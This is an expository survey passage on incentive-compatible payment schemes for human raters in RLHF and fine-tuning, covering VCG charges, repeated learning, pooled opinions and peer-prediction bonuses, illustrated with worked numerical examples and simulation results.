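These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual errors should be much smaller. The usual large-sample approximation gives a standard error of 0.14 to 0.22 for the least certain difference at 1,000 comparisons, and 0.06 to 0.09 at 5,373. If the linear model is right, a few thousand comparisons may therefore be enough to make lying unprofitable in practice, but not enough to prove it with this formula.

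Using the features of a real language model would make the case much harder. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards. For that many features, Theorem 1 would require more than 8.39 million comparisons per rater to apply, and about 2.5 billion to bring the bound down to 1. With 5,373 comparisons, the theorem covers at most 103 features. Developers would have to summarise policies in a small number of features and hope that nothing else mattered to the raters.

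The other is to raise the stakes. If values can differ by 10 instead of 2, κ rises from 9.52 to about 22,000, and the bound at 1,000 comparisons rises to 74. This is because a rater with strong preferences almost always makes the same choice, so her labels show which option she prefers but not by how much. The bound is therefore least useful for raters who care a lot about the outcome, although they have the most to gain from misreporting.

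### The electricity simulation

Landolt and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated households that adjust their heating and cooling when the grid is short of power. A household's discomfort in each room grows with the square of the change in its electricity use. The researchers drew the cost of this discomfort at random, between 10 and 50 cents per squared kilowatt-hour, and had the planner find 15 kilowatt-hours in total. Each household had 15 possible allocations, giving 225 ordered pairs.

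To simulate lying, they drew one household's labels from the Bradley-Terry model with its cost parameters shifted up or down by 0.1 or 0.2. They compared VCG with pay-as-bid, which pays each household its own estimated cost. The table shows the largest gain across 20 runs, with 1,000 comparisons per household.

| Shift in reported costs | Largest gain under pay-as-bid | Largest gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
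| -0.2 | -0.40 | -0.04 |
| -0.1 | -0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

The gains from lying under pay-as-bid are unsurprising, because a household that overstates its costs gets more money for the same effort. Under VCG, the largest gain was 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, and exaggerating more did not increase the gain. With few comparisons, households sometimes gained by lying under VCG too, as expected from the proof.

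The result supports the view that the formula is very cautious, but it is limited evidence about strategic behaviour. The simulated household told only four simple lies, each of which applied the same shift to every room. A real participant might look for the lie that benefits her most, such as exaggerating only where the decision is close. The labels also came from exactly the model the planner used to interpret them, rather than from people.

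When all households were honest, the total cost approached the optimum at the predicted rate of 1/√K. The researchers ran this test 50 times, with up to 1,910 comparisons per household.

### Learning and paying over many rounds

Developers who train one model from one set of labels are in the one-shot case. If they keep updating a model for the same raters, they have to decide how often to stop and ask for more labels. Landolt and colleagues' repeated version alternates between exploration and exploitation. During exploration, each rater makes K comparisons and receives a fixed payment of 2BL for each, enough to cover the most harm the two options could do to her. During exploitation, the developers use all the estimates so far to choose a policy and charge VCG payments.

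Each exploration phase lasts K rounds, while the exploitation phase in stage s lasts about (5/6)K√s rounds. With K at 1,000, the first stage has 1,000 rounds of comparisons followed by 833 rounds of exploitation. Stage 100 has 1,000 rounds of comparisons followed by 8,333 rounds of exploitation, and by the end of that stage exploration has taken up about 15 per cent of all rounds.

The researchers measure success by regret, the total shortfall over T rounds compared with always choosing the best option. Theorem 2 shows that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The same limit applies to the total a rater can gain by lying and to the total an honest rater can lose by taking part.

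The exponent comes from a trade-off. If the developers spend T^a rounds on exploration, they lose up to a fixed amount per round. Their estimates then have an error of about 1/√(T^a), so they lose roughly T^(1-a/2) over the remaining rounds. More exploration increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two are equal when a is 2/3.

Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the average gain from lying falls towards zero, which Landolt and colleagues call asymptotic truthfulness. When the number of rounds rises a thousandfold, the limit on the total gain rises about a hundredfold, and the limit on the average gain falls to about a tenth. Because the total gain can keep growing, a rater who adds up her gains over several years may still find lying worthwhile, even if she gains almost nothing on any one day. Developers who release a few models a year would also have a very small T, unless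 they counted each day of use as a round.

The proof is also limited because it compares honest and dishonest labelling by one rater while keeping everyone else's labels the same. Over several stages, other raters might respond to what they see, for example by exaggerating more after a policy they dislike. The theorem doesn't cover a rater who expects this and considers how her labels now will affect theirs in later stages.

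In the simulation, the average regret over 2,000 rounds fell at about the predicted rate of T^(-1/3). The researchers used five comparisons per exploration phase, which satisfies the theorem's condition only if there are two or fewer features.

### Reports in numbers instead of comparisons

The alternating phases come from Kandasamy and colleagues, whose participants report numerical values. In their main example, a cloud company gives each customer a level of service. The customer doesn't know in advance how much it will be worth to her, so she reports its value afterwards, and each report is a noisy measurement. The company tries every level of service on every customer for free during the exploration phases, and charges estimated VCG prices between those phases.

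The maximum gain from lying is again of order T^(2/3), so learning from comparisons does not increase the exponent. Landolt and colleagues link this to earlier findings that comparisons are not fundamentally harder to learn from than numbers under the Bradley-Terry model. Their linear features also allow them to use D-optimal design, which can cover infinitely many options with a number of comparisons that depends on the number of features, while Kandasamy and colleagues have to try every item on a finite list.

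Kandasamy and colleagues give explicit constants, which are also large. With three options, values between 0 and 1, and reports with a standard deviation of 0.5, their limit on the total gain from lying is about 278,000 over a million rounds, or 0.28 per round. For 3,000 rounds, the limit is higher than the total value at stake.

They also examine a choice that Landolt and colleagues settle without much discussion: whether to learn from reports made during the exploitation phases. Using all the reports wastes less data, and it gave lower regret in their simulation of ten people competing for one item over 3,000 rounds. But a customer's reports then affect which options the company tries next. The guarantee against lying weakens by a factor that grows with the number of customers, and it holds only if the others don't change how they report over time. When the company uses only the exploration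 reports, the guarantee holds whatever the others report. Developers worried about strategic raters would probably do better to accept the wasted data.

The company can also choose who bears the cost of uncertain prices, by using cautious estimates that favour the customers or optimistic ones that favour itself. With cautious estimates, an honest customer's possible loss doesn't grow with the number of other customers, but the company may have to pay customers instead of charging them. That would be less awkward for a developer who already pays raters a wage.

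Customers who know their values can state them at the start. If the company learns only from exploration reports, honesty is exactly optimal for these customers, not just approximately. A developer might likewise let raters replace their estimated values with stated ones, though few raters would be able to do so.

### Whether a better scheme could learn faster

Without payments or strategic behaviour, good algorithms for this kind of trial-and-error problem achieve regret of order √T. Ignoring constants, that is around 1,000 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). Several results show when the difference is unavoidable.

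Kandasamy and colleagues prove that a loss growing as T^(2/3) over T rounds is unavoidable for their problem, even if everyone is honest. They measure the losses of the company, the customers and the group as a whole relative to a VCG mechanism that knows all the values. For any algorithm, there is some case in which the largest of these losses, with the group's multiplied by the number of customers n, is at least (1/50)(n-1)^(4/3) T^(2/3). The prices make the problem hard because, to charge a customer correctly, the company has to know the best outcome without her, which may be very different from the outcome it wants to use. It must therefore use rounds to learn about options it would otherwise drop.

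Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) had earlier found a similar limit for a different reason in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*. They studied online advertising, where each advertiser states once what a click is worth and the platform learns how often people click. The correct charge depends on how many clicks an advertiser would have received after a different bid, but the platform never sees clicks on adverts it didn't show. They proved that an always truthful, deterministic mechanism for two advertisers must ignore the bids in every round it learns from, so its regret over T rounds is at least of order T^(2/3). For more than two advertisers, they needed an extra condition on how bids affect the allocation.

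Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, used randomness to bring regret close to √T for the same advertising problem. Honesty is then best on average over the mechanism's random choices, but once those choices are known, an advertiser may find that lying would have been better. *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) presents a mechanism without randomness whose regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The earlier lower bound implies that, with two advertisers, such a mechanism can achieve this only when one is clearly better, and must have much larger regret in some close contests.

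Developers can't simply adopt these faster methods. An advertiser can lie only about what a click is worth, because the platform counts the clicks itself, whereas a rater supplies all the evidence about her own values and can lie in every label. Kandasamy and colleagues stress this difference and say the advertising results are not comparable to theirs. Their lower bound doesn't strictly apply to comparisons either, but it concerns the difficulty of learning VCG prices, which developers would also face.

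Hao and Duan's scheme for repeated labelling does not need to learn such prices. It also aims for regret that vanishes on average, but it weights workers' feedback and gives truthful workers more influence or pay over time.

All the schemes with VCG payments also assume that a person's values stay the same from round to round. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, drop this assumption for auctions in a market that changes with each decision. A dishonest bidder can then push the market into a bad state, and many rounds may pass before the seller notices and recovers. Their algorithm updates its prices only at the end of each episode. The episodes grow longer over time, and each begins with a waiting period to let the market settle. The average regret per round then approaches a level that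 the seller can make as small as desired, but not zero. Developers would face a similar problem if each new model changed what its users wanted from the next one.

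## Payments when the outcome is one fine-tuned model shared by everyone

The planner in Landolt and colleagues' scheme can ask one household to use less electricity and leave the next one alone, but a developer who fine-tunes a language model usually releases the same model to everyone. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) adapts the VCG payment to this situation. Its participants are customers of a fine-tuning service, not hired raters. They might be departments of one company, or hospitals in one city, that share a model because separate ones would cost too much.

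Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The reward model gives every answer a score of zero or more, and the highest score has to be 1 (in another version, all the scores have to add up to 1). A policy's value to a member is the average score of the answers it gives. With w for a group's size and v for this average, the developers look for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i v_i(\pi) - D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

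where D is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. It can be the usual KL penalty with weight λ, but the theory allows others. It treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the model can learn any policy.

Every group's scores have the same ceiling, so a group can't report that its members care more than other people do. It can get the same effect on training by reporting more members, so a single rater with a large stake looks like a large group.

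### What misreporting gains when nobody pays

Sun and colleagues first show that truthful reporting is rarely a group's best strategy without payments. By their Theorem 4.2, a group that gives at least two different scores, none of them zero, can gain by lowering the score of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report. The policy then moves probability from that answer to answers the group likes better. Suppose a group of one rater has true scores of 1 and 0.4 for two answers, nobody else has a preference, the starting model gives both answers equal probability, and λ is 1. If the group reports 0.4 as 0, the better answer's probability rises from 65 to 73 per cent.

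Theorem 4.3 covers groups whose lowest score is already zero, which can't use this trick. They can still exaggerate their middling scores, but the right direction depends on the policy they would otherwise get. For the KL penalty, Sun and colleagues' test for a profitable lie about answer z simplifies to

$$t(z) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left( r_i(z) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] \right)$$

where rᵢ(z) is the group's true score for z and the last term is the average score it gets from the honest policy. The group gains by overstating answers that are better than this average and understating those that are worse. Take a group that scores three answers at 1, 0.6 and 0. If the policy gives them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.68, and the group should understate the middle answer. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is 0.38, and it should overstate it. So this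 lie takes some knowledge of what the others want, while the one in Theorem 4.2 takes none.

A group whose scores are all 0 or 1 has no middling scores to distort. It can only lie about its size.

### A charge that counts the penalty

The adapted payment treats the penalty as if it belonged to one more participant, who wants the model to stay as it is and always reports honestly. Write O(π) for the total value of a policy to everyone except one rater or group. The charge is

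$$p = \max_{\pi}\,[\,O(\pi) - D(\pi)\,] - [\,O(\pi^*) - D(\pi^*)\,]$$

where π* is the policy the developers train. The ordinary VCG proof still works, because nobody's report can change the penalty for a given policy. Sun and colleagues' Proposition 4.4 states that honesty about both scores and size is a dominant strategy, that an honest group never ends up below zero, and that charges are never negative.

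Suppose three raters value two answers, in dollars, at (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). The starting model gives each answer half the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the raters are groups of four, two and one members, and each member would pay 50 cents for a top score. The totals are $2 for answer 1 and $1.50 for answer 2, so the trained policy gives answer 1 with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62. Without rater 1, that probability would be σ(-1.5), or 0.18.

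| | Rater 1 reports (2, 0) | Rater 1 reports (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answer 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Value to rater 1 | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| Loss in value to raters 2 and 3 | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| Change in the penalty | -0.19 | +0.21 |
| Charge | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| Value minus charge | 0.77 | 0.53 |

If raters were charged nothing, rater 1 would gain 61 cents by doubling her report, but with the charge she loses 24 cents. Understating doesn't help either, because a report of (1, 0) cuts her charge to 10 cents but leaves her with only 65 cents.

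If the developers left out the penalty row and charged her only for the other raters' losses, she would gain 15 cents by exaggerating. With the row included, they credit her with 19 cents for an honest report, because it pulls the policy back towards the starting model. If she exaggerates, she pushes the policy past the starting model and pays for the extra distance on the other side.

This method works only when the training objective is a sum with one term per participant. Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model for the worst-off group. For some rules of that kind, no payment can make truthful reporting each rater's best choice. For example, suppose developers ignore the penalty and choose the share of answer 1 that makes the less satisfied of two raters as well off as possible. If one rater values answer 1 at a dollars and the other values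 answer 2 at $1, the share is 1/(1 + a). It falls from a half when a is 1 to a quarter when a is 3, because a rater who values an answer more needs less of it to be equally satisfied. To stop a $3 rater from claiming to be a $1 rater, the developers would have to charge at least 75 cents more for a report of $1 than for a report of $3, but to stop the opposite lie, they could charge at most 25 cents more.

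For training rules that are sums, two truthful payment rules can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Holmström's uniqueness result required a set of possible values without gaps, but group sizes are whole numbers, which leaves gaps. Sun and colleagues get round this by using a group that likes all answers equally, which has no effect on training whatever its size. One can therefore turn any report into any other by gradually reducing the preferences to indifference, changing the group's size, and gradually introducing the new preferences. Each small step determines how much the payment can change, provided that similar reports lead to similar policies, which they do under a KL penalty.

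If the developers also never want to pay anyone, they have to charge at least the VCG amount. They can't always charge more. Suppose the starting model almost never gives the only answer a group likes, and everybody else wants the other answer. That group gets next to nothing from the trained model, so any extra fee would leave it with a net loss. A developer who hires raters can drop the condition of never paying anyone and give them a flat wage.

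### Errors in the scores and in the training

Developers who fit reward models to labels will get the scores slightly wrong. Theorem 4.12 shows that if no score is off by more than ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. This is the same kind of limit as Landolt and colleagues', multiplied by the size of the group. The factor of 2 arises because the two policies being compared may be misvalued by ε in opposite directions. For a group of 100 with errors of up to 0.05, the limit is 10, and the best possible policy is worth 100 to the group.

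The condition is hard to meet because ε has to cover every answer the model might give. A reward model can be accurate on the kinds of answers that raters compared and badly wrong on others.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for the scores it uses. In practice, training will fall short of the maximum of total value minus penalty by some amount η. The VCG proof then limits a rater's gain from lying to η, but η is measured on the total for all raters, so it may be large compared with the value one rater places on the model. If a thousand raters together value a model at $1,000 and training comes within 1 per cent of the best result, the limit is $10 for a rater who may value the model at only $1.

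### One more training run for each rater

Finding each leave-one-out optimum takes a separate training run, so n raters or groups require n runs in addition to the one that produces the model. This may be practical for three hospitals, but almost certainly not for 300 raters.

Errors in these extra runs don't affect a rater's incentive to be honest, because she can't influence a run that ignores her. But they can easily be larger than her charge, because the charge is a small difference between two large numbers. In the example, rater 3 pays 3 cents because the others would get a total of $1.62 without her and $1.59 with her (both after the penalty). If the run without her fell 2 per cent short of that $1.62, her charge would disappear.

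Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The one that takes less computation uses the versions of the model that developers save during the main run, so it needs no extra training. For each rater, developers pick the saved version that is best for the other raters and treat it as the model they would have trained without her. Charges can't be negative because the final model is among the saved versions. But the saved versions depend on the rater's own report, so the proof of truthfulness no longer holds. Sun and colleagues think this dependence is too complicated to exploit in practice.

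Calculating payments from saved versions of the model is easy to exploit in the two-answer example. Suppose the share of answer 1 moves steadily from 0.50 to its final value during training. If everyone is honest, it ends at 0.62. Raters 1 and 3 together would like 0.82, so the best saved version for them is the last one, and rater 2 pays nothing instead of 10 cents. If she reports (0, 1.5) instead of (0, 1), the two answers tie and the share stays at 0.50. She still pays nothing, and the policy is worth 50 cents to her instead of 38. Under the full charge, she would have paid 26 cents and ended up worse off than if she had been honest. She doesn't need to choose the exaggeration precisely, since doubling her honest report would still leave her with 41 cents. A real model changes in many more ways during training, but the weakness is general because the saved versions lie between the starting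 model and the final one, while the policy the others want may lie beyond the final one.

The other shortcut is to train a model without the rater but stop early. Her report doesn't affect that run, so reporting truthfully is still her best strategy. But the unfinished model may be worse for the others than the final one, and then the developers owe her money. If the run without rater 3 stopped at a share of 0.55, they would owe her 5 cents. This seems the better compromise for developers who already pay wages, though it still requires a shortened run for every rater.

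### The experiments on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They avoided most of the training by fine-tuning one model on each reward model and then averaging the models' weights in different proportions, a technique called Rewarded Soups. The mechanism chose from a finite list of these merged models, so it could find the best model with any one group left out by searching the list. The proof requires a list that the groups' reports can't affect. If a developer built the list from those reports, a group might gain by changing what was on it.

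In one game, a group that wanted harmless answers faced a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, one group wanted faithful summaries of Reddit posts and the other wanted good summaries by a general measure of quality. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. The researchers tried two lies. A group could multiply its size by a factor α, or it could report

$$\beta \, r_{\text{own}} + (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

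With β above 1, the group subtracts part of the other group's scores from its own, so it has to know what the other group wants. Both lies got the group a model it valued more, but in every game the charge rose enough that lying never left the group better off than honest reporting.

The appendix gives figures for three groups. In the game below, four people want helpful answers, five want harmless ones and three want funny ones. The first group lies about its size.

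| Claimed size as a multiple of true size | Value to the group | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | -1.83 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | -2.51 |

A group of four that claims to have six members changes nothing, because the same merged model still wins. If it claims twelve, its favourite model wins, but the group pays much more than that model is worth to it.

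The second column is the most useful part of these figures because it shows how much a group could gain by lying to a real language model's developers if it were not charged for doing so. The last column could hardly have come out differently, since in every row it equals the true total for all three groups minus 6.51, the best total the other two could have had alone. An honest report makes the mechanism pick the highest true total on the list, so no lie can beat it when the developers know all the values exactly. No people took part, and the groups' sizes were invented.

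A separate simulation, with five groups, ten possible answers and 100,000 random draws, tested the lie from Theorem 4.2. One group moved a small amount of score from its least favourite answer to its favourite. Moving 0.01 gained the group about 0.0087 on average without a charge, and lost it about 0.0008 with one. When the lie was ten times smaller, the gain without a charge was 8 times smaller, but the loss with the charge was 77 times smaller. The charge therefore hardly penalises slight exaggeration. However, the liar's loss equals the loss in the total, so a single liar who loses almost nothing also does almost no harm.

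### Charging for a pooled opinion

Park and colleagues apply the same principle to raters who divide a probability of 1 between the possible answers. They assume that a rater's loss is the distance d between her true opinion and the pooled one, plus whatever she has to pay. The developers choose the pooled opinion q that minimises the total distance to all the reported opinions P, and charge rater i

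$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, q) - \min_{q'} \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, q')$$

She pays for the distance she adds for the others. (The printed formula has her own opinion inside the sums, which must be a slip, because the general VCG rule just above it uses the other participants' values.) Park and colleagues prove that this payment rule makes honesty a dominant strategy and minimises the total distance. They also point out that q is easy to compute, whereas the best outcome in a general VCG mechanism can be very hard to compute.

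The best way to pool opinions depends on the distance d. If d is the KL divergence of the pooled opinion from the rater's, the best q is the normalised geometric mean. If one rater's opinion is (0.6, 0.4), two others hold (0.2, 0.8), and all three report honestly, the pooled opinion gives the first answer 0.31. The dissenting rater is 0.17 away from the pooled opinion and pays 0.07, so her total loss is 0.24. She could move the pooled value to exactly 0.6 by reporting 0.98 for the first answer, but she would then pay 0.76.

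Park and colleagues use the minimum rule in their example of a lie, but their payment formula covers that rule only as the limit of a family of rules. As the rules approach that limit, the distance between any two different opinions grows without bound, so the formula gives no usable charge for the minimum rule itself.

The scheme also assumes that a rater's loss follows the particular distance that matches the developers' pooling rule, and that one unit of loss is worth one unit of money to her. She reports her opinion but not how much she cares about it, so a rater with a large stake pays and counts the same as one with a mild preference. Sun and colleagues' groups can at least express a larger stake through their size. Park and colleagues' experiments did not test the payment.

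They suggest that a government might charge raters through taxes if it regulated large models, or that a company such as OpenAI might use personalised negative payments. They acknowledge that most existing RLHF systems do not charge raters.

### Search raters and regression

The idea of paying people who care about a trained model is older than RLHF. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) begins with a search company that hires people to score web pages for given queries and trains a ranking function on their scores. For the query "Jaguar", an animal lover might give the carmaker's site an unfairly low score so that pages about the big cat move up. A car enthusiast might then respond by scoring the carmaker's site unfairly high. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026), in the same line of work, lists feedback for language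 models among the places where this problem arises.

In this setup, each rater has her own view of the right score for every item, and cares about some items more than others. The company fits the function with the lowest average error across all raters. If it measures error by squared distance, a rater can gain by lying even in the simplest case. Suppose one rater thinks the right score for an item is 2 and another thinks it is 0. If both report honestly, the company settles on 1, and each has an error of 1. If the first rater reports 4 instead, the company settles on 2, and her error is zero.

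Dekel and colleagues add VCG payments, in which each rater pays an amount equal to the other raters' total error under the fitted function. If the first rater is honest, her own error is 1 and she pays 1 for the other rater's error, for a total of 2. If she reports 4, her own error falls to 0 but she pays 4, for a total of 4. The argument works for any measure of error.

They also consider, as Sun and colleagues do not, that a rater labels only a sample of the items she cares about. A rater who cares about animals, for example, may label honestly and still give a distorted picture of her interests if her batch contains few questions about them. If her average error on the sample is always within ε/2 of her average error on everything she cares about, she can gain at most ε by lying. The number of labels needed grows with 1/ε², as in Landolt and colleagues' scheme, although the errors in that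 scheme come from random choices rather than the selection of items.

The company must draw each rater's sample to match her interests. For a search engine, it would have to know that the animal lover mostly cares about animals before it asked her anything. Developers who give all their raters the same random prompts don't meet this condition, and the result would not cover a rater with a stake in some rare kind of question.

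Dekel and colleagues thought that moving money to and from internet users might be infeasible, and they expected VCG to fail where the company can't compute the best fit. In their slides on the same work, they also worried that the payments have no upper limit and that there is no obvious way to make people willing to take part.

Payments have no limit because the measure of error has none. If two raters' ideal scores are 1,000 and 0, the compromise is 500, and each owes 500², or 250,000. Sun and colleagues' scores can't exceed 1, so an honest group of w members never pays more than w. Whether raters would be willing to take part is a harder question.

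### Whether a rater would rather stay out

Landolt and colleagues' guarantee that people don't lose by taking part requires an outcome that leaves a person out without harming her. A shared model doesn't offer one. As with ordinary VCG payments, the fair comparison is with the leave-one-out optimum, the policy a rater would still get if she refused to label.

If a rater stays out, the others' reports determine the policy and she pays nothing, just as if she had reported that all answers are equally good. Reporting honestly is at least as good for her as any other report, so she can't do better by staying out.

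Sun and colleagues define individual rationality as requiring only that an honest group doesn't end up below zero. Zero is the right benchmark for a service that can refuse access to groups that don't join. Their proof contains the stronger result that an honest group's value minus its charge is at least what the policy trained without that group would be worth to it. This result covers a model that everyone gets anyway, and it also suits preference labels, which show only differences in value.

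The same reasoning partly answers Dekel and colleagues' worry that raters, who have only errors and charges, would all end up below zero even in the best case. But they would also suffer errors if they stayed out. If the company refunds each rater an amount equal to the lowest total error the others could have had without her, she is never worse off than she would be under the function fitted to the others' scores.

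In the two-answer example, all three raters do better by taking part, though not by much:

| Rater | Takes part and pays | Stays out | Nobody trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Rater 3 gains less than 3 cents, which would not pay for the time it takes to label one pair. Noise weakens the guarantee by the same 2wε as before, so an error of 3 per cent in her fitted scores would be enough to cancel it.

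More seriously, the last column shows that every rater would be better off if the developers had left the starting model alone and charged nobody. Training raises the total value of the policy only from $1.75 to $1.81, while the three raters pay about 60 cents between them. Each rater takes part because the others' reports would otherwise move the model against her.

This happens because the raters are almost evenly opposed. If all three valued answer 1 at $1 and answer 2 at nothing, each would pay 3 cents and end up with 92 cents, compared with 50 from the starting model. But disagreement is the reason for using VCG payments, so developers should expect cases like the first one. Paying each rater a flat wage of 25 cents would leave all three better off than if nobody had trained the model. The wages would cost the developers 75 cents, and they would get about 60 cents back in charges.

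## Effort, and bonuses for agreement or known answers

A rater has to read two answers and work out which she prefers before she can report a preference. The three raters in the two-answer example gained between 3 and 41 cents by taking part under VCG payments, which isn't much for careful reading. Many hired raters probably have no stake in the outcome, and the payments give them no reason to read the answers.

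### A rater with nothing at stake

A rater who doesn't care how the model behaves values every policy at zero. Like a flat wage, VCG leaves her equally well off whatever she reports, unless her labels change the policy. If they do, she pays for the other raters' loss and gains nothing. If a fourth rater like this had joined the other three and reported that answer 1 was worth $1 more to her, she would have paid 9 cents.

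For such a rater, the honest report is indifference, which under the Bradley-Terry model means labelling by coin flip. If the answers appear in random order, she can do this by always clicking the left one. If she instead follows her instructions, reading both answers and marking the better one, she ends up worse off, because the payment formula treats her judgement of quality as a personal preference and charges her for it.

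### One rater among many

Raters who do have a stake gain less from careful work as the pool grows. Suppose the developers keep Sun and colleagues' penalised objective, with λ as the weight of the KL penalty, but average the n raters' values instead of adding them up. (A sum would let a large group that agrees push the policy very far from the starting model.) If the starting model gives two answers equally often, the trained policy gives answer 1 with probability

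$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i d_i\right)$$

where dᵢ is how much more rater i values answer 1 than answer 2. A rater with a difference of d moves p by about p(1-p)d/(nλ). To express her charge in dollars, the developers multiply the whole objective by n, and the charge comes to about p(1-p)d²/(2nλ). That is half of what the shift is worth to her, and she keeps the other half as a net gain. All these amounts shrink in proportion to 1/n.

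The table shows the exact figures for a rater who values answer 1 at $10 more than answer 2, with λ at $1 and the other raters evenly divided. The last column converts her net gain into time at $50 an hour.

| Raters | Share of answer 1 | Value of the shift to her | Charge | Net gain | Time the gain pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.1% | $2.31 | $1.11 | $1.20 | 86 seconds |
| 100 | 52.5% | 25 cents | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 9 seconds |
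| 1,000 | 50.25% | 2.5 cents | 1.25 cents | 1.25 cents | 0.9 seconds |

If she doesn't yet know which answer she prefers, this net gain is what she can earn by finding out. In a pool of 1,000 raters, it doesn't pay for one second of reading. She would need a stake of about $640 to justify an hour's work.

### When VCG rewards finding out

Under VCG, a rater's net gain equals the amount her report adds to the total value, so in the pool of 1,000 her reading is worth only 1.25 cents to all the raters together. If reading costs her more than that, the group is still better off if she doesn't read.

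Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, prove in general that when values are private, VCG leads people to gather the efficient amount of information beforehand and then selects the efficient outcome given what they have learned. *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (2025) relies on this result for auctions in which bidders can secretly study an item before bidding. With common values, where one person's information bears on what the outcome is worth to someone else, Bergemann and Välimäki show that no mechanism can in general achieve both efficient information gathering and an efficient outcome.

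This result is little help to a developer, because "efficient" counts only the raters' own values and costs. If the 1,000 raters represent a million users with the same tastes, her reading is worth about $12.50 to the users, but she still earns 1.25 cents from it. When developers ask raters to judge quality on other people's behalf, the private-values assumption doesn't hold.

*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes a way to motivate people who could learn their own values but don't bother. Each person predicts the margin of a vote between two options, then votes, and the majority wins. The planner pays generously for accurate predictions. A person who suspects that her own value is correlated with everyone else's can predict better by learning it. With a large enough reward, people keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated to one another,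 and in a large group such errors cancel out. In favourable equilibria the better option almost always wins, and even in bad ones the group does no worse than a planner who picks an option without asking anybody. The proof puts no limit on the planner's spending, so it doesn't show that the method is affordable.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction, which dates from 2005, pays a rater according to how her label compares with other raters' labels. In the simplest version, described in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), two raters judge the same item, and each gains 1 if they agree and loses 1 if they don't. A rater who hasn't looked at the item can only guess, so she expects to match her peer half the time and earn nothing. If careful readers agree 70 per cent of the time, a rater who reads expects to earn 0.4. At a dollar per unit, that is 40 cents per comparison, however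 many raters the developers hire.

The payment also rewards honesty, but only if a rater believes that others probably saw what she saw. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives the example of a rater who sees x and believes her peer saw x with probability 0.7 and y with probability 0.3. If a match pays 1, she expects 0.7 from reporting x and 0.3 from reporting y. But a rater who likes blunt answers and knows that 80 per cent of raters prefer polite ones earns more by marking the polite answer. This incentive may be acceptable when raters are estimating quality, but it removes the differences between raters that VCG payments need to measure.

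Another problem is that raters can agree without reading. If everybody always marks the first answer, everybody gets the full payment. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, solve this particular problem for comparisons by using three answers and three raters. Suppose a rater compares A with B. One peer compares C with B, and another compares C with A. The rater earns a bonus if her label matches the first peer's (both choose the first answer listed, or both choose the second) and pays a penalty if it matches the other's. In symbols, with labels of 1 for the first answer and -1 for the second,

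$$\text{payment} = s_i s_j - s_i s_k$$

If a rater finds answer A better than answer B, that is some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect her peers to prefer a third answer, C, to B and A to C. With Bradley-Terry scores of 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B, marking A earns her 0.92 on average and marking B costs her 0.92. If every rater always marks the first answer, the bonus and penalty cancel and they earn nothing.

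Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that each rater does best by being honest if the others are honest. This is weaker than VCG's guarantee, which holds whatever the others do. If all raters use the same strategy, no strategy pays them more than honesty, although they would earn just as much if they all reversed their labels.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) extend agreement payments to full rankings and to raters who differ from one another. They score each rater by how many pairs she puts in the same order as one randomly drawn peer. They tested the payment on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75 per cent of these people would have earned a positive amount with their real rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. To limit differences in taste, the researchers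 used only women aged 30 to 49 who had taken over five minutes to rank the sushi and had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan. They warn that the assumption of similar raters may fail on polarised subjects such as politics.

The three-answer payment also has a weakness when raters can use a shortcut that orders answers consistently, such as always choosing the longer one. Each rater then earns 2 when C's length falls between the other two, which happens in a third of cases, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.67. If honest raters follow a shared order of quality but make mistakes 15 per cent of the time, they average only 0.33. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes raters see only one signal about each pair.

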